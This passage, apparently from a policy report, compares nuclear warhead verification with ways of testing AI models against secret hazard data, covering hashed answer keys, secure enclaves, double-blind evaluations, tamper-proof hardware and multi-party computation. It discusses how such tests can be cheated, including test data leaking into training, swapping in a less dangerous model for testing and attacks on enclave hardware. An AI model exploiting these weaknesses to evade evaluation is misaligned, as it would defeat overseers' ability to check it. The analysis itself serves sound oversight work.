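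Philippe and colleagues address the problem with the source by having both parties monitor its output, each with its own instrument. This would detect a fault, but possibly only after the fault had exposed part of the preload. They accept that the protocol protects only a host who follows it, and see this as an advantage because a host who cheats risks revealing real information.

Marleau and colleagues also say that repeating a measurement on a warhead is harder than repeating a computation. A real measurement might take tens of minutes or hours, and they don't think more than some tens of measurements per item are realistic. That limit seems manageable for a few rounds of random choice, but it is a more serious problem if the parties need many repetitions to detect small differences.

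Finally, a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the person who takes part in it, because an outsider who reads the transcript can't rule out that the two parties made it up. This is a disadvantage in arms control, where other countries may want evidence that the host and the inspector aren't colluding.

### Encrypted measurements and neural networks

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a method that encrypts the measurement physically. The host places a foil of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam. The inspector measures the combined effect of the foil and the warhead and can compare it with that of the same foil and the reference, but can't separate the foil's effect from the warhead's. Kowitt and colleagues added such a foil to their circuit so that even the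 few counts the inspector sees don't directly describe the item.

*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) proposed a neural network that classifies the measurement while it is still encrypted. Encryption protects the data from the computer that processes it, but the method seems to bring back the problem of authenticating complicated digital equipment.

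*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes replacing the reference warhead with a neural network. Lyu and colleagues argue that an inspector can't be sure a reference warhead is genuine, and that the host can't be sure it won't leak secrets.

In Lyu and colleagues' scheme, neutrons from the item pass through a plastic plate with a random pattern of holes, some of which the host has filled. The plate scrambles the image, so the inspector can't work out the item's shape. A neural network uses the scrambled neutron counts to determine whether the item contains enough uranium, at high enough enrichment, for a weapon. The researchers trained it on simulations of genuine items and of fakes with less uranium or lower enrichment.

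Loose pieces of uranium with the right mass and enrichment also pass as genuine. Lyu and colleagues regard this as desirable because it shows that the network isn't relying on secret details of the design. But it makes the scheme an attribute test, which could show that no uranium has gone missing but not that the object is a warhead.

All the evidence so far comes from simulations, and the paper gives no error rate for the trained network. The two parties would have to train the network together on data that the host declares about its nuclear material. The amount and composition of that material are often secret, so the training could disclose what the barrier is supposed to hide. Both sides would also need to check that nobody had trained the network to accept a particular fake, which is probably harder than checking a threshold.

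### No treaty has used a barrier for warheads

No treaty has ever relied on an information barrier to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. Kowitt and colleagues add that no state has even tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

Treaties have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers rather than warheads, since these delivery vehicles are large and easier to count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, counted deployed warheads but not those in storage. It expired in February 2026. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* cites Glaser's view that negotiators had avoided verifying warheads partly because doing so might expose classified information.

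Inspectors have used radiation detectors to answer easier questions. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep its SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron signatures because they carried different arrangements of warheads. Under New START, inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm a host's declaration that an object was non-nuclear. That measurement is much less likely to reveal secrets, because if the declaration is true, there is no warhead to learn about.

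*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed this history and found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, which relied on declarations, satellites and inspections with mostly simple measurements. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker is therefore fairly optimistic about verifying AI treaties, provided that researchers develop ways to inspect hardware without exposing private data.

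The history supports his point that rivals will accept some intrusive inspections. It provides little evidence about information barriers, because the successful treaties avoided the measurements that would have required them. The barriers' lack of use doesn't prove that they can't work, because governments never agreed to limit individual warheads in storage and so had little need to finish the equipment.

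### How chemical weapons inspectors limit what they see

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, use a simpler form of the same idea. They visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, and plant owners worry that analyzing their samples would reveal trade secrets.

The inspectors bring an instrument that separates a sample into its component chemicals, breaks up the molecules and records the masses of the fragments. The pattern of masses identifies each chemical. In the normal mode, an inspector can examine the patterns for everything in the sample, including a company's secret ingredients. In a restricted mode, the software compares the patterns with an agreed database and reports only matches. If there are none, the inspector learns only that the sample contains nothing in the database.

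This is a template test with many templates, but here a match counts against the host. The reference data come from known chemicals that laboratories can measure independently, so the inspector avoids the hardest problem with warhead templates, which is the need for a genuine specimen from the host's own arsenal. The host can also examine the inspectors' equipment before they use it.

If the software reports a doubtful match, the restriction prevents the inspector from checking the rest of the data to see whether a harmless product caused it. The plant's owner may then have to permit a fuller analysis, or the inspectors may send the sample to an accredited laboratory abroad, which the owner may like even less.

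A restricted search also finds only what is in the database. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, more than a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. States can correct such gaps fairly openly because the convention's lists are public, but the list of hazards used for AI may itself be secret.

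## Can an AI model be tested against hazard data that its developer never sees?

A test of an AI model usually involves two secrets, whereas a warhead inspection protects only one, the host's design. The developer wants to hide the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The government that wrote the test wants to hide the questions, because they may be hazardous and because a developer who has seen them can prepare the model for them. So each side is both a host protecting its own secret and an inspector seeking assurance about the other's.

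At present, either the evaluator or the developer usually has to expose its secrets to the other. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends the questions to the developer's servers in readable form and relies on a promise that nobody will store them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, warn that even an honest developer may accidentally let questions leak into later training. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data for about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. Developers rarely take the opposite risk of exposing their model to the evaluator, and as far as Trask and colleagues know, none has ever given an outside evaluator readable frontier weights just to keep a test secret.

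Researchers have proposed several ways to protect both secrets:

| Method | Hidden from the developer | Hidden from the tester | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answer key | The answers, but not the questions | The model | A score, on the developer's word |
| Secure enclave | The questions and answers | The weights and some of the code | Whatever both sides agreed to release |
| Jointly verified data centre | The questions and answers | The weights and code | An agreed result, such as pass or fail |
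| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | At most the answers | The weights | A score and a proof that it is correct |
| Secure multi-party computation | The tester's inputs | The developer's inputs | An agreed result |

These methods measure how a model performs on particular questions. A certificate would have to bound what the model does for every attacker and every use, and a test score doesn't provide that bound, even when the questions are secret.

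### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing tests on dangerous subjects with the questions in plain text and the answers hashed. A *hash function* turns a text into a short fingerprint. Anyone who has the text can compute its fingerprint, but working backwards from the fingerprint to the text is impractical, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole fingerprint. Websites store passwords as hashes so that a thief who steals the file doesn't get the passwords.

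The test is made in four steps:

1. Several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes the answers, mixing in the question each time, and sends the readable questions and hashed answers to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
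4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.

A developer then puts the questions to its own model, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches. The developer keeps the model, and not even the auditor reads the answers. The test mainly takes the experts' time, plus some computing.

Each question needs a single answer with one correct spelling, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer must also be hard to guess, because an attacker can hash one candidate after another until one matches. Bricman recommends a slow hash function and gives an example setting at which each guess takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor. Hashing each answer together with its question forces the attacker to start a new search for every question. The table shows the longest a search could take at that speed.

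| Kind of answer | Candidates | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A probability to two decimal places | 101 | 1.7 hours | 1 minute |
| One of the 7,776 combinations in the earlier five-stage example | 7,776 | 5.4 days | 8 minutes |
| One of a billion possible texts | 1,000,000,000 | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |

Hashing therefore does little to protect the secrets that matter most in a hazard model, such as the chance that a step succeeds or which combination of known options works, though it protects obscure names better.

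Language models make guessing easier because they can put the most likely answers first. A model whose first answer is wrong may still give the right one in its first hundred attempts, and the attacker can use the hash to identify it. Bricman replies that such a model arguably had some of the knowledge already. That is partly true, but a confirmed answer is much more useful than a hundred guesses if each guess takes weeks to check in a laboratory.

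The readable questions are a risk too, since they draw attention to the subjects that experts worry about. Bricman suggests mixing in less sensitive questions, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong, or 10% while getting all of them right. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but the score alone can't rule them out.

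Finally, nothing stops a developer from reporting a false score, so hashed answers are of little use to a rival government, though they help a developer learn what its own model can do.

### A hidden list of dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. They want to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but the list could help an attacker if it leaked, and customers' orders may be trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system, hides both the list and the orders. It also uses fingerprints, but they depend on a secret key that is split among several servers.

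In simplified form, SecureDNA checks a stretch of DNA, x, as follows:

1. The company's software computes a fingerprint H(x) and disguises it by raising it to a random power r.
2. The servers together raise the result to a secret power k. None of them sees x or holds the whole of k.
3. The company's software undoes r, which leaves H(x)ᵏ.
4. It sends H(x)ᵏ to a database that holds H(y)ᵏ for every dangerous sequence y. The database reports any match.

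The arithmetic takes place in a number system where nobody can practically recover r or k from the results.

If the list contained ordinary hashes, a thief could hash every published pathogen genome and look for matches. With SecureDNA, each guess requires help from the key servers, which can limit how many requests they answer. SecureDNA's developers tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. In principle, a government could add a secret sequence without revealing it to those companies, although a refused order would give the customer a hint.

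Unlike a test, the screening applies to every order. If a synthesiser provably can't run without a clean screening result, everything it ever makes is guaranteed to have passed screening against the hidden list. This is the synthesiser that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, with a hazard set that the machine's owner can't read.

A chatbot's developer can't easily copy SecureDNA's method, which looks for exact matches with a list of hazardous DNA sequences and their predicted variants. The same advice can be worded in many ways, and each wording would have a different fingerprint.

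### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that hides code and data even from the company operating the machine. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so an operator who reads the memory directly sees only encrypted data. The chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops.

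The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, a process called *attestation*. Before sending any data, each user compares this hash with the one they expect. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compute the expected hash. The chip maker keeps the lowest layers of software secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

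This arrangement works well when both sides can read all the code. But in an AI test, the developer may want to hide how the model runs, and the evaluator may want to hide how the grading works. Each might suspect the other's hidden code of copying data out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues answer that even secret code is made of basic operations that aren't secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The enclave can confirm that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere.

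A double-blind test then goes like this:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and code, and the evaluator uploads the questions and grading code. They may exchange dummy versions first, to make sure that everything fits together.
4. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
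5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should receive it.

### The first double-blind tests

OpenMined ran a small test of this in 2024 with the UK institute and Anthropic. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own, and the institute hosted the biology questions. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test used five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test missed the main goal, because neither Anthropic nor the institute was protecting a real secret.

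Google DeepMind (2026) announced a more serious attempt on 27 August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model whose weights are private. It used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, and other subjects such as self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

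Trask and colleagues describe the tests but report neither the model's scores nor any timings. Their only figure for computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from the chip maker Nvidia. The tests are therefore evidence that two organisations can agree to such an arrangement and make it run, but not that it is accurate or efficient at scale. The main difficulty was writing legal agreements and reviewing code, and Trask and colleagues say this work now holds the method back.

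The privacy protection was also weaker than the design promises. The engineers couldn't get Gemini to run using only open-source operations, so nobody could inspect all the code or check it against a list, and AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also can't fully rebuild part of the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to vouch for the enclave. An enclave is supposed to protect users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was also the party AVERI was hiding its questions from. This arrangement may be good enough for an auditor who mainly fears accidental leaks, but a Chinese institute testing an American model would probably want stronger protection.

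AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so the model's full responses left the enclave. That is reasonable for a trusted auditor, but if the questions were about weapons, a foreign evaluator might learn more from the answers than from the score. Two rivals would want the grading done inside the enclave, which is harder when the answers are long text.

Governments can also attack hardware in ways that companies usually can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not been tested enough in the real world for anyone to be confident in their security. The report says that if the flaws can't be fixed, secure tests between states could take several years to achieve.

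The same report also describes how an enclave can hash the model's weights during the test and again when the model is in use. Matching hashes show that the model in use is the one that was tested. This would answer a rival's worry that the developer had submitted a less dangerous model for testing.

### Hardware that rivals might both trust

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger protection for the chips. Ammann and Dalrymple co-wrote it, and ARIA commissioned the work. The design, flexHEG, puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys. The design would be open source so that every government could study it.

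A government could load encrypted questions into such a device, a developer could load a model, and only the result would leave. The second processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring a test at regular intervals during training and blocking further training if the model scored above a threshold.

This approach requires new hardware and a supply chain that all parties can monitor. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also see limits that better hardware won't remove. A device can check a claim automatically only if somebody has stated the claim precisely, and some notions of "safe" are too vague for that. Listing every worrying capability in advance will probably also be difficult, so the hazard set may still be incomplete.

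Another option is to protect a whole building. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, propose a data centre that two rivals build, inspect and guard together, perhaps in a neutral country. It would work with the developer's own data centre:

1. While a model trains or runs at home, equipment there issues *cryptographic commitments*. These are short codes that fix what the data are without revealing them.
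2. The developer later sends the data to the neutral site in encrypted form. Computers there check them against the commitments, so the developer can't substitute a different model.
3. The other government sends its secret tests.
4. The computers run the tests, give both sides the result and delete the data.

Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent, but either side might keep the power to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's agreement. The report recommends publishing the infrastructure's design so that outsiders can look for faults, but keeping at least some of the test content secret.

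If the automated result were ambiguous, a human assessor could look at the data and send out a single yes or no. The report suggests that this signal could be as simple as a flag visible to both sides from outside the building. But a person's memory can't be wiped, so in the most extreme version, assessors would live and work in isolation for years afterwards. The report considers this unworkable in most cases.

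The joint data centre partly solves the problem of who examines the equipment last, because both sides can watch it continuously, but it leaves the problem of tiny circuits that troubled warhead inspectors. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly check the entire structure of an advanced chip after it is made, and that techniques which might do so would destroy the chip. They suggest a second, independent check on the network cables, where simpler hardware would be enough. If a cheat had a 20% chance of defeating one check and a 5% chance of defeating the other, the chance of defeating both would be 1%, provided the two were independent.

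Construction of such data centres could plausibly begin now, according to the report, but nobody has publicly described robust solutions to some of the security problems. The report calls the feasibility of these data centres a major crux for AI verification.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip or building. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. The tester sends the questions, and the developer runs the model and produces a proof of how many correct answers the committed weights produced. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights.

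This would fix the honesty problem with hashed answer keys, and Bricman suggests combining the two. But the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. A government could wait to reveal them until the developer had committed to the weights, which would make the first result fair, but the test could not be reused. The developer would also have to prove every step of the slow hashing that protects the answers, which would take a lot of computation.

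The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is computing time. zkLLM, a 2024 system, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, according to its developers. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 questions would take about ten days on one machine. Some frontier models have more than a trillion parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per question, or 800 days on one machine for the whole test. Many machines could share the work, and newer systems are probably faster. But Harack and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale, and doubted whether they could be used to answer most questions about AI governance.

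Zero-knowledge proofs work better for software flaws. Cheesecloth, a tool presented in 2023, lets someone prove that a program has a flaw without revealing the input that triggers it. Its makers demonstrated it on old versions of real software, including the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which exposed private data on a large share of the world's web servers. The program was public, and only the prover knew the input.

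An intelligence agency could use this method to show that a secret cyber test contains genuine flaws. Showing that an AI model can't find them would be much harder, because that claim would have to hold for every possible conversation with the model.

### Computing with secret numbers

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Trask and colleagues describe how an enclave could do this, but cryptographic methods can do it without requiring the parties to trust a chip.

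One way is to split each number into random pieces. Suppose a state's secret figure is 0.1, or 100 thousandths. The state picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 730, and keeps it. It sends its rival 370. The pieces add up to 100 if counting restarts at 0 after 999, but either piece alone is only a random number. The two sides can add, multiply and compare numbers in this form by exchanging more random-looking messages, and they put the pieces together only for the final answer.

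Satellite operators, especially military ones, often keep their precise orbits secret, so researchers have used secure multi-party computation to estimate the risk that two satellites will collide. Each operator enters its satellite's predicted position and speed, with the uncertainty in both, and the calculation returns only the probability of a collision. The prototypes worked, although commercial operators have mostly preferred to give their data to an organisation they all trust. The United States and China have no such organisation for biological hazards.

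Satellites are an easier case because everyone agrees on the laws of motion and only the inputs are secret. A hazard model is similar if its structure is public and only its numbers are secret, as with the event tree that DHS used to assess the risk of biological attacks.

In the three-step attack described earlier, an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1q to 0.24q, where q is the secret chance of completing the last step. The limit on uplift is 0.02. Suppose two states have different secret estimates of q, and agree to use whichever is larger:

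| | q | Uplift (0.14q) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state's estimate alone | 0.1 | 0.014 | Pass |
| Second state's estimate alone | 0.2 | 0.028 | Fail |
| Joint calculation with the larger value | 0.2 | 0.028 | Fail |

The joint calculation takes the larger of the two states' estimates, which is cautious because the system passes only if both estimates allow it. The first state alone would have approved this system, but the second had reason to reject it. The calculation releases only the word "fail", although the first state can infer from it that its rival's estimate was too high to pass.

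The calculation would need very little computing power, because it consists of one comparison and a little arithmetic. Running a large language model this way would be far slower, which is a good reason to use enclaves for the model and keep this method for the numbers.

The states still need the public figures for the first two steps. If those figures came from experiments in which volunteers attempted the steps with and without the AI system, 0.028 is an estimate for people like the volunteers, and a more skilful attacker might get more help. The calculation would give an upper bound on uplift only if somebody had proved limits on what any attacker in the agreed class could achieve with the system, and had not overestimated what attackers could do without it.

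### Could the hidden calculation be a proof?

An enclave or a joint data centre can run any program that fits on its hardware, so it could run a verifier instead of a test. One government would supply a secret hazard model, the developer would supply the weights, and the machine would reveal only whether the system met the specification. This would require no new kind of secrecy, but nobody has a hazard model good enough to use or a verifier that could prove that a large language model meets such a specification.

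If a proof already existed, its owner could use zero-knowledge methods to show that it is valid without revealing it. A 2024 system called zkPi does this for theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It could handle only a minority of the theorems in Lean's main mathematical library, and a proof about an AI system would probably be much longer.

zkPi makes the theorem public, and the theorem for an AI certificate would include the world model. A state could publish a cryptographic commitment to the model instead of the model itself. This would not help its rival judge what the model covers, but it would stop the state from secretly switching to a more lenient model for the next certificate.

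## What would such a test still reveal, and how could it be cheated?

Suppose the hidden calculation works as intended: two rival governments enter their secrets into a machine, which shows only "pass" or "fail" and then erases its memory. Each government can still learn something from the verdict, and neither knows whether the other entered its data honestly. Warhead inspectors face similar difficulties, but they are worse with a hazard model.

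### An object and a standard

| | Warhead inspection | AI test against a secret hazard model |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties check | An object | An AI system |
| What they check it against | A reference warhead or agreed thresholds | The hazard model |
| What is secret | The object's design | The AI system's weights and the standard itself |
| How the standard changes | Hardly at all for one type of warhead | With every relevant discovery |
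| How the host can cheat | By presenting a fake object | By presenting a different AI system or weakening the standard |
| What a pass has to rule out | That this object is a fake | Serious help with any attack, including attacks nobody has listed |

The last row matters most. Anything that isn't in the hazard set passes the test. By contrast, a warhead inspector with a genuine reference doesn't need a catalogue of possible fakes, because anything that differs measurably from the reference fails.

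*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that arms control checks rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate independently against objective standards. It finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system in advance.

Unlike a warhead, a hazard model can also leak secrets when scientists revise it. In the three-step attack described earlier, the AI system's uplift is 0.14q, where q is the secret chance of completing the last step, and the limit is 0.02. Suppose a state certifies the system in January using a q of 0.1, which gives an uplift of 0.014. In June its scientists find that q is 0.2, so the uplift is 0.028, which is above the limit, and the certificate is wrong. If the state withdraws it, a rival can infer that the state has discovered something about how attacks succeed, and roughly when. The state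 can hide the discovery only by leaving the false certificate in place.

### What a verdict gives away

Anyone who knows the public figures can infer from a pass that q is at most 0.143. How much has a rival learned from that? Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, proposed a measure for warhead inspections that also works here. It compares the probability that the inspector gave to the true answer before and after the measurement:

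learning = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

The unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to halving the possibilities. For a plain verdict about a fixed number, the formula reduces to log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the rival had given that verdict. If the rival initially thought every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely, it expected a pass with probability 1/7. A pass then gives the rival log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and a fail gives it about 0.2 bits.

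A rival that had expected a pass with 90% probability would learn about 0.15 bits from seeing one. If it had expected a pass with 1% probability, it would learn 6.6 bits. So the state with the secret can't calculate how much a pass would reveal without knowing how likely its rival thought a pass was.

Macdonald and Kemp make this point more generally. For a class of warheads that vary slightly, they split the inspector's average learning into two parts:

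average learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

Θ stands for the secret properties, X for the measured data, p_true for the true probabilities and p₀ for the inspector's initial beliefs. The first term measures how closely the data track the variation between warheads. The owner can calculate it without assumptions about the inspector, and so knows the minimum it will give away. The second term measures how much the data correct the inspector's mistaken expectations, and it has no general upper limit. For a single fixed number such as q, the first term is zero, so the amount revealed depends entirely on the rival's beliefs.

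When two states enter their own estimates and the machine uses the larger, the leak is also uneven. A state that entered 0.1 and sees a failure learns that its rival's value is above 0.143. The rival, which entered 0.2, already knew the system would fail and learns nothing. The first state has reason to think somebody has found the last step easier than its own scientists did, and might look at that step again.

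A dishonest state can exploit this by entering a false estimate. If it enters 0, the verdict depends on its rival's estimate alone. If it enters 1, it can veto almost any useful AI system its rival wants to certify, and nobody can see that the number is absurd because secure multi-party computation keeps false inputs secret too.

Repeated tests reveal more. If a rival can choose a new limit after each answer, ten yes-or-no answers narrow q to about a thousandth of its original range, as with the plutonium threshold in a warhead inspection. Fixing the limit in advance is a defence, but a rival can get much the same effect by testing different AI systems against the same limit. Without AI, the attacker in the example has a 0.1 chance of completing the first two steps.

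| Chance of completing the first two steps with the AI system | Uplift | Passes if q is at most | Verdict if q is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.04q | 0.5 | Pass |
| 0.24 | 0.14q | 0.143 | Pass |
| 0.34 | 0.24q | 0.083 | Fail |

These three verdicts place q between 0.083 and 0.143. A state could build AI systems specifically to narrow this range, but it might not need to, because successive versions of an improving model would narrow it too.

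### Limits, noise and delay

The simplest protection is to limit the number of queries. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that SecureDNA's key servers answer only as many queries as the world's DNA makers could plausibly need. The system also looks for customers whose pattern of matches suggests they are trying to reconstruct the list.

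This works because an enormous number of sequences could be on the list and each query tests only one. A single probability such as q is much easier to find. Even three well-chosen queries would narrow q to an eighth of its range, so the parties would have to set the query limit very low. But certifying each AI system uses up a query. If the treaty allowed three a year, developers would have to hold back most of their models or release them untested.

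The machine could test ten models together and report only whether they all passed. This would reveal less, but if any failed, nobody would know which.

The machine could also add noise by reversing its verdict at random a quarter of the time. Each answer would then reveal at most about 0.19 bits on average instead of one, so ten answers would typically narrow q to about a quarter of its range instead of a thousandth. But a dangerous system would pass one time in four. If the parties ran the test five times and took the majority verdict, the error would fall to about 10%, but the rival would have five answers to learn from.

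The machine could stop a rival from averaging the noise away by drawing a random number once and reusing it. In a simulation of 10,000 warheads, Macdonald and Kemp added a secret random amount to what the inspector measured. The inspector grew more confident over 100 measurements, but settled on an estimate that was off by 9.5 on average, when the true values were around 40.

That is good for secrecy, but a fixed error in a hazard model could be disastrous. If the machine used 0.08 for q when the true value was 0.2, it would approve the same dangerous system every time. The designers could avoid this by only adding to q. If they added a random amount between 0 and 0.1, no unsafe system would pass, but honest developers would have some safe systems rejected. With a true q of 0.1, the safe system in the middle row of the table would fail 57% of the time.

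Macdonald and Kemp describe a general conflict between catching fakes and protecting secrets, because catching fakes calls for measurements that reveal more. Noise doesn't remove this conflict, but the parties can choose which mistakes they would rather make.

Delaying a verdict protects a secret only if the secret loses its value in the meantime. If a government holds back a verdict for six months, the vendor may have fixed the relevant software flaw by then. A pathogen's properties will be the same in twenty years, so a late verdict reveals as much about biology as a prompt one. Delay also means that people may already be using the AI system before the verdict is released.

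### If the machine gives up its secrets

A verdict leaks a few bits of information, but anyone who broke into the enclave could get the whole hazard model. People with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial secure enclaves. This matters between states because the machine has to be on somebody's territory, and a government can spend years attacking it in a well-equipped laboratory.

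A government may also have power over the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's guarantees fail if the secret numbers in its chips leak or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys used to authenticate those chips. A Chinese ministry might not trust an American chip maker with those keys, since American officials could order the company to hand them over.

For the verification methods it considers, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* requires only that the hardware start up solely with approved software, and that disabling this feature without leaving evidence be impractical. Tamper-proof hardware would be better but isn't essential. This is sensible if the main danger is a false result, because the parties can throw the result away and repeat the test. Evidence of tampering is less useful to a state whose hazard model has been copied, because it doesn't undo the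 copying.

Rivals can sometimes use both sides' technology instead of choosing which to trust. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a warhead-tracking system that computes every fingerprint with both an American and a Russian hash function, so a forger would have to break both. Two states could similarly run an AI test on an American chip and a Chinese one and compare the results. This would expose a chip that reported a false verdict, but it would also put the secret hazard model on both chips, so a thief could steal it by breaking into either one.

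### A model that scores harm can search for it

A hazard model is dangerous both because of the facts in it and because it can be used to search for harmful options. The verifier uses it to estimate how much harm a particular output would cause, but someone else could run the same estimate on thousands of options and keep the worst. A more accurate model is better for both purposes, and the search might find dangerous options that the model's makers never thought of.

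A study of drug discovery software demonstrated this in 2022. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, had been invited to speak at an arms control conference in Switzerland about how such software could be misused. They normally used their software to avoid toxic molecules, but for the conference they used it to look for them. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), within hours the software produced 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a nerve agent. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and said they had never thought about misuse before.

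Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted, and some predictions may have been wrong. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and said the world already has enough of them.

This is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of a new weapon. Terrorists who want a nerve agent don't need a new one, and they would probably find an agent harder to make and use than to choose. But a hazard model for an uplift certificate would also have to cover those harder steps, so it could help an attacker look for the easiest complete route to an attack, which a toxicity score can't do.

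Urbina and his co-authors recommended that developers offer such models through an online interface instead of letting people download them, and that scientists have a hotline for reporting misuse. They also called for more ethical training. Baum and colleagues later suggested controlling access to protein design tools in a similar way and recording any hazardous designs so that DNA screeners can look for them.

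An online interface stops people from copying a model but still lets them ask it questions, so it also needs a limit on queries. A limit would be more useful here than it is for protecting q, because a search through thousands of candidates needs thousands of answers. At a few answers a month, the search would be too slow to be practical.

### Is the secret hazard set genuine?

A state may reveal too much, but it can also cheat by testing AI systems against a worthless hazard set.

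Much depends on who supplies the questions. A government that wants to reassure a rival about its own country's AI gains from an easy test. A rival supplying the questions has no reason to make them easy, although it might make them unreasonably hard to keep a competitor's product off the market. But the rival can't ask about hazards it doesn't know about. If only American officials know about a software flaw, a Chinese test won't show whether an American model would help somebody find it. Wide coverage would require secret questions from both governments, and each would have to decide whether the other's were real.

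Warhead inspectors have a similar problem with their reference warhead, even if they pick it at random from a deployed missile. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) say that establishing a genuine reference is an open problem. They think a complete solution will require classified knowledge of who has had custody of a country's weapons.

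Inspectors can't pick out a genuine hazard set at a missile base, as they might a genuine warhead. The nearest equivalent would be the set that a government uses for its own protection, for example to screen DNA orders or to test AI systems before its ministries use them. Perry and Zhukov reason similarly about warhead records. The United States and Russia have good reasons to keep their internal databases accurate, because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose a second, fake set of records. A government would run less risk by faking a hazard set, because satellites can sometimes show that a warhead isn't where the records put it, but they can't show that a list of software flaws is incomplete.

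The parties could instead agree on properties that the set must have, such as containing at least 300 tasks in certain categories. Vavrek and colleagues note that a list of warhead attributes may be incomplete, which would let a fake pass every test, and that the list itself may be sensitive. Both problems would recur here. A government could meet the requirement with old and familiar hazards, and an honest list of categories would show what the government fears.

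It could also pad the set with meaningless tasks that every model fails. If only 30 of the 300 tasks are real, a model's failure on all 300 is no more evidence of safety than its failure on those 30.

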